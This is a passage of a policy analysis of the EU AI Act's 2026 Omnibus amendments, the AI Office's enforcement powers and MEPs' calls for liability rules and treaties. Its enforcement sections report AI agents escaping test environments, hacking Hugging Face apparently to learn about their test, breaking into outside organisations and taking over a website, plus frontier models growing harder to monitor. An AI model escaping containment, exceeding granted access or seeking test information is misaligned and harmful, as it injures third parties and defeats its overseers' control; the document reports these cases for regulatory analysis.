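The losses came from the three groups to the right of the European People's Party, whose combined support fell from 182 votes to 33. Most of their members abstained because they wanted more deregulation. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said in the debate that the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations held similar views. The Patriots also moved to reject the deal, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

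The three groups account for 135 of the 174 abstentions, so most abstentions were not a defence of the original Act. That defence came from members of the Greens and The Left, who argued that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act. Most of The Left voted against the law, but most Greens voted for it. Both groups welcomed the ban on nudifier systems.

National divisions also mattered. Only seven French MEPs voted for the final law, while nine opposed it and 57 abstained. According to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*, the French abstentions came from several groups and included most of the French members of Renew and the Socialists.

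Five sitting MEPs had signed the negotiators' letter against the third draft of the Code. Voss, Hahn, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak voted for Parliament's position in March, while Benifei did not take part in the vote. This does not necessarily mean that the four had changed their minds about frontier models, since the letter concerned models and the delay concerned high-risk systems. They also may not have supported every part of the text. A member who disliked the delay could still have voted for the text because it included the ban, or because its fixed dates seemed better than the Commission's uncertain ones.

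### What the law changed, and who was satisfied

Besides granting a delay, the final law eased several requirements for industry. Machinery makers have to comply only with their own sector's safety rules, which must provide equivalent protection. A product no longer counts as high-risk merely because it contains an AI function that assists the user, if a failure would not endanger health or safety. Companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized enterprise category keep some of its exemptions.

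Some developers of general-purpose models, however, face a stronger regulator. The AI Office gains exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group develops both. National authorities remain in charge in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Office can inspect premises and must receive adequate staff and funding. These powers cover finished products such as chatbots and add to the Commission's existing powers over the models.

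Kokalari told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", in a speech quoted in Parliament's announcement of the vote. That describes the high-risk rules fairly well but not the Act as a whole. McNamara more accurately said that the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The delay did not satisfy those who considered the Act excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo mainly objects to the demands on high-risk systems. This objection has some force, because a later date does not make a requirement cheaper to meet, and the law removed duties only in limited areas such as machinery.

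Businesses were also dissatisfied with the EU's dozen or so simplification packages. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the process too slow and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said it was "drowning in the inertia" of technical negotiations. Because these comments also cover laws on energy, defence and chemicals, they are only indirect evidence of what companies thought of the AI law.

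One smaller delay did affect companies that develop generative AI. The Act requires them to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027, which ACT (2026), an association of app developers, supported. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026 for systems placed on the market before August. The main demands fared as follows:

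| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay for high-risk systems | Signatories of the July letter | 16 months for sensitive areas, to 2 December 2027; 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028 |
| Two-year delay for general-purpose models | Signatories of the July letter | None: duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| Pause of the model rules until at least August 2028 | Meta | None: enforcement, including for frontier models, still set to begin on 2 August 2026 |
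| A start date that companies can plan around | German AI Association | Granted |
| AI requirements for machinery and radio equipment through sectoral law | DigitalEurope | Granted for machinery only |
| Marking of AI-generated content from 2 February 2027 | ACT | 2 December 2026 for existing systems |
| No delay and no reopening of the Act | EDRi and other civil society groups | Rejected for high-risk systems; model duties kept their dates |

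## Are the rules being enforced, and do MEPs want more of them?

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. By early December it had used only the mildest of them, the power to request information. The main test case is from July, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Several MEPs responded to this and similar incidents by calling for tougher enforcement, new liability rules or an international treaty.

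### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission five main powers over developers of general-purpose models, roughly in order of severity:

| Power | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance | Since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | None announced |
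| Require measures | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern | None announced |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| Fine the developer | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or did not cooperate | None announced |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in sequence. It can fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model, although it must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case.

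If a developer does not answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the developer ignores the second request too, it risks a fine.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code. Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access. In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for EU access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

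### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as "very cooperative". Developers of frontier models received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

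Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The news service MLex named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the AI Office is using the Code as the standard even for Meta, which refused to sign it, although the law lets non-signatories comply by other means.

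The AI Office has also started explaining how it interprets the Code. Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer may consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors are already doing so. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the AI Office told signatories in July that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks the Code singles out, which is close to the interpretation the Act's negotiators defended in 2025.

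In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

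The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so and could start that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its AI safety unit had about 40 in September, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). With tens of models expected to pass the compute threshold, that could mean about one person per model. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, and has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. These steps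 should help the office find problems, but evaluating a frontier model takes far more work than reading a developer's documents.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, got out of a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, according to The Next Web. They then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to get information about the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

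Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That hardly describes a model that escapes from a laboratory test. Lawyers therefore argued in October that both incidents were outside the Commission's authority, Constantin reported.

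Other texts support the Commission's position. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market and for safety measures throughout its life. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties begin with the large training run, long before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

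The exemption outranks the recital and the guidelines because it is an article of the law. Yet if it covered everything that happens before release, the duty to deal with risks from development would have little effect. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, but one way to reconcile the exemption with the duty is to leave models that never reach the market outside the Act, and to require developers that do release a model to show that they managed the risks during its development.

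The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if they risked a fine whenever a test went wrong. That argument is weaker when a test harms someone who had no part in it.

The Commission may not need to win the general argument, because if Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for work before release would not cover it. The Commission would still have to show a risk at EU level, which may be why it asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened before 2 August, when the power to fine began. But the duties had applied since August 2025, and some failings may have continued after the power began.

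The duty to report serious incidents has had some effect. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face break-in. In September, after OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report and said, "We have seen many losses of control recently" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026).

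A company can file a report without accepting that the Act covers its tests. The Act may not have required a report on the Hugging Face hack. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, the disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and an attack on a software platform does not clearly qualify. The Code is more specific and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model.

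### What industry has said since August

Developers have talked more about their own practices than about the law. In August, OpenAI promised to work with national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers on safer ways to run high-risk tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI also disclosed that Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured a test and let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet. Anthropic had reported a similar misconfiguration a week earlier. These cases complicate the argument for more external testing, since an outside evaluator can also fail to contain a model. They are a reason to set rules for how all evaluators, including developers, run such tests.

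In September, OpenAI said that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs in training, evaluation or deployment, according to PYMNTS. This is fair for public disclosure but less convincing for reports to EU regulators, because the Code sets deadlines for those reports and lists what they must contain. OpenAI added that it was working with dozens of government agencies worldwide.

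Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity tests of its models after adding safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned publicly about the risks of advanced AI. Von der Leyen echoed the warning in her State of the Union speech in September and called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the possible investigations.

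The trade associations made their main 2026 statements on the Act before enforcement began. In January, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that the Act's success depended largely on "more realistic compliance deadlines". In May, CCIA and DigitalEurope both called the Omnibus deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Neither association appears to have taken a prominent position since August on the information requests or on new liability rules. Both wanted the Act simplified further, so they are unlikely to welcome additions to it. But the argument about deadlines no longer helps developers of new frontier models, who already have duties under the Act and can now be fined.

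### What MEPs want

Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, is one of the Commission's sharpest critics. According to Uuk, he said on a Politico podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast. Virkkunen, by contrast, said in Dublin in October that the existing Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

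Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. Voss proposed international inspections modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's, along with mandatory testing before release, incident reports and liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The EU already requires developers to evaluate frontier models and report serious incidents, so inspections would be the larger change. Inspectors could check information that developers now mostly report themselves.

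Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules for the United States and China, similar to arms control agreements. McNamara also wanted talks with both countries. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, rejected self-regulation and proposed a global forum. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said the technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's warnings.

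Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" by demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules. Lagodinsky replied that escaped agents and better hacking abilities were reasons to strengthen safeguards.

Kokalari's objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Stricter enforcement of Article 55 would mainly raise costs for the American companies that build most frontier models, though it would also raise them for Mistral. New liability rules could apply to thousands of European firms that develop or use AI products.

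The treaty proposals face a different obstacle, the US government's opposition to international regulation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with them, but said it would take time.

### The dispute over liability

Several MEPs want the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Soares reported that Benifei argues a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Victims must still prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when an AI system made the decisions. Voss, who was Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, said that the EU had neglected liability since the start of the current term. Other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act.

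Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, replied for the Commission during the October debate. He said the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

That second point does not help much in a case like Hugging Face's. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a victim does not have to prove fault, but only individuals can claim compensation. A company hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on national law.

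The withdrawn directive would have filled only part of the gap. Victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault, though under certain conditions a court could have presumed that this fault caused what the company's AI system did. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems, a category that does not automatically include a frontier model under test.

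Van Sparrentak wants something closer to product liability. She told Parliament that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Applying that principle to a company harmed by an AI agent would require a new law, since reviving the old proposal would not be enough.

### The November open letter

Other MEPs focused on enforcing the existing law. In November, Reinier van Lanschot of the Netherlands and Lukas Sieper of Germany backed an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government. Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, launched the letter, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk, its signatories ask the Commission to follow up its information requests by using its full powers, up to fines and removal from the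 market.

The signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, such as the computing power they use and their evaluation results. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The request is practical, given the size of the AI Office, and meeting it would take money and staff more than new legislation. The signatories also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI and argue that all these measures would benefit European companies.

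The Commission has not committed to further binding rules. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.
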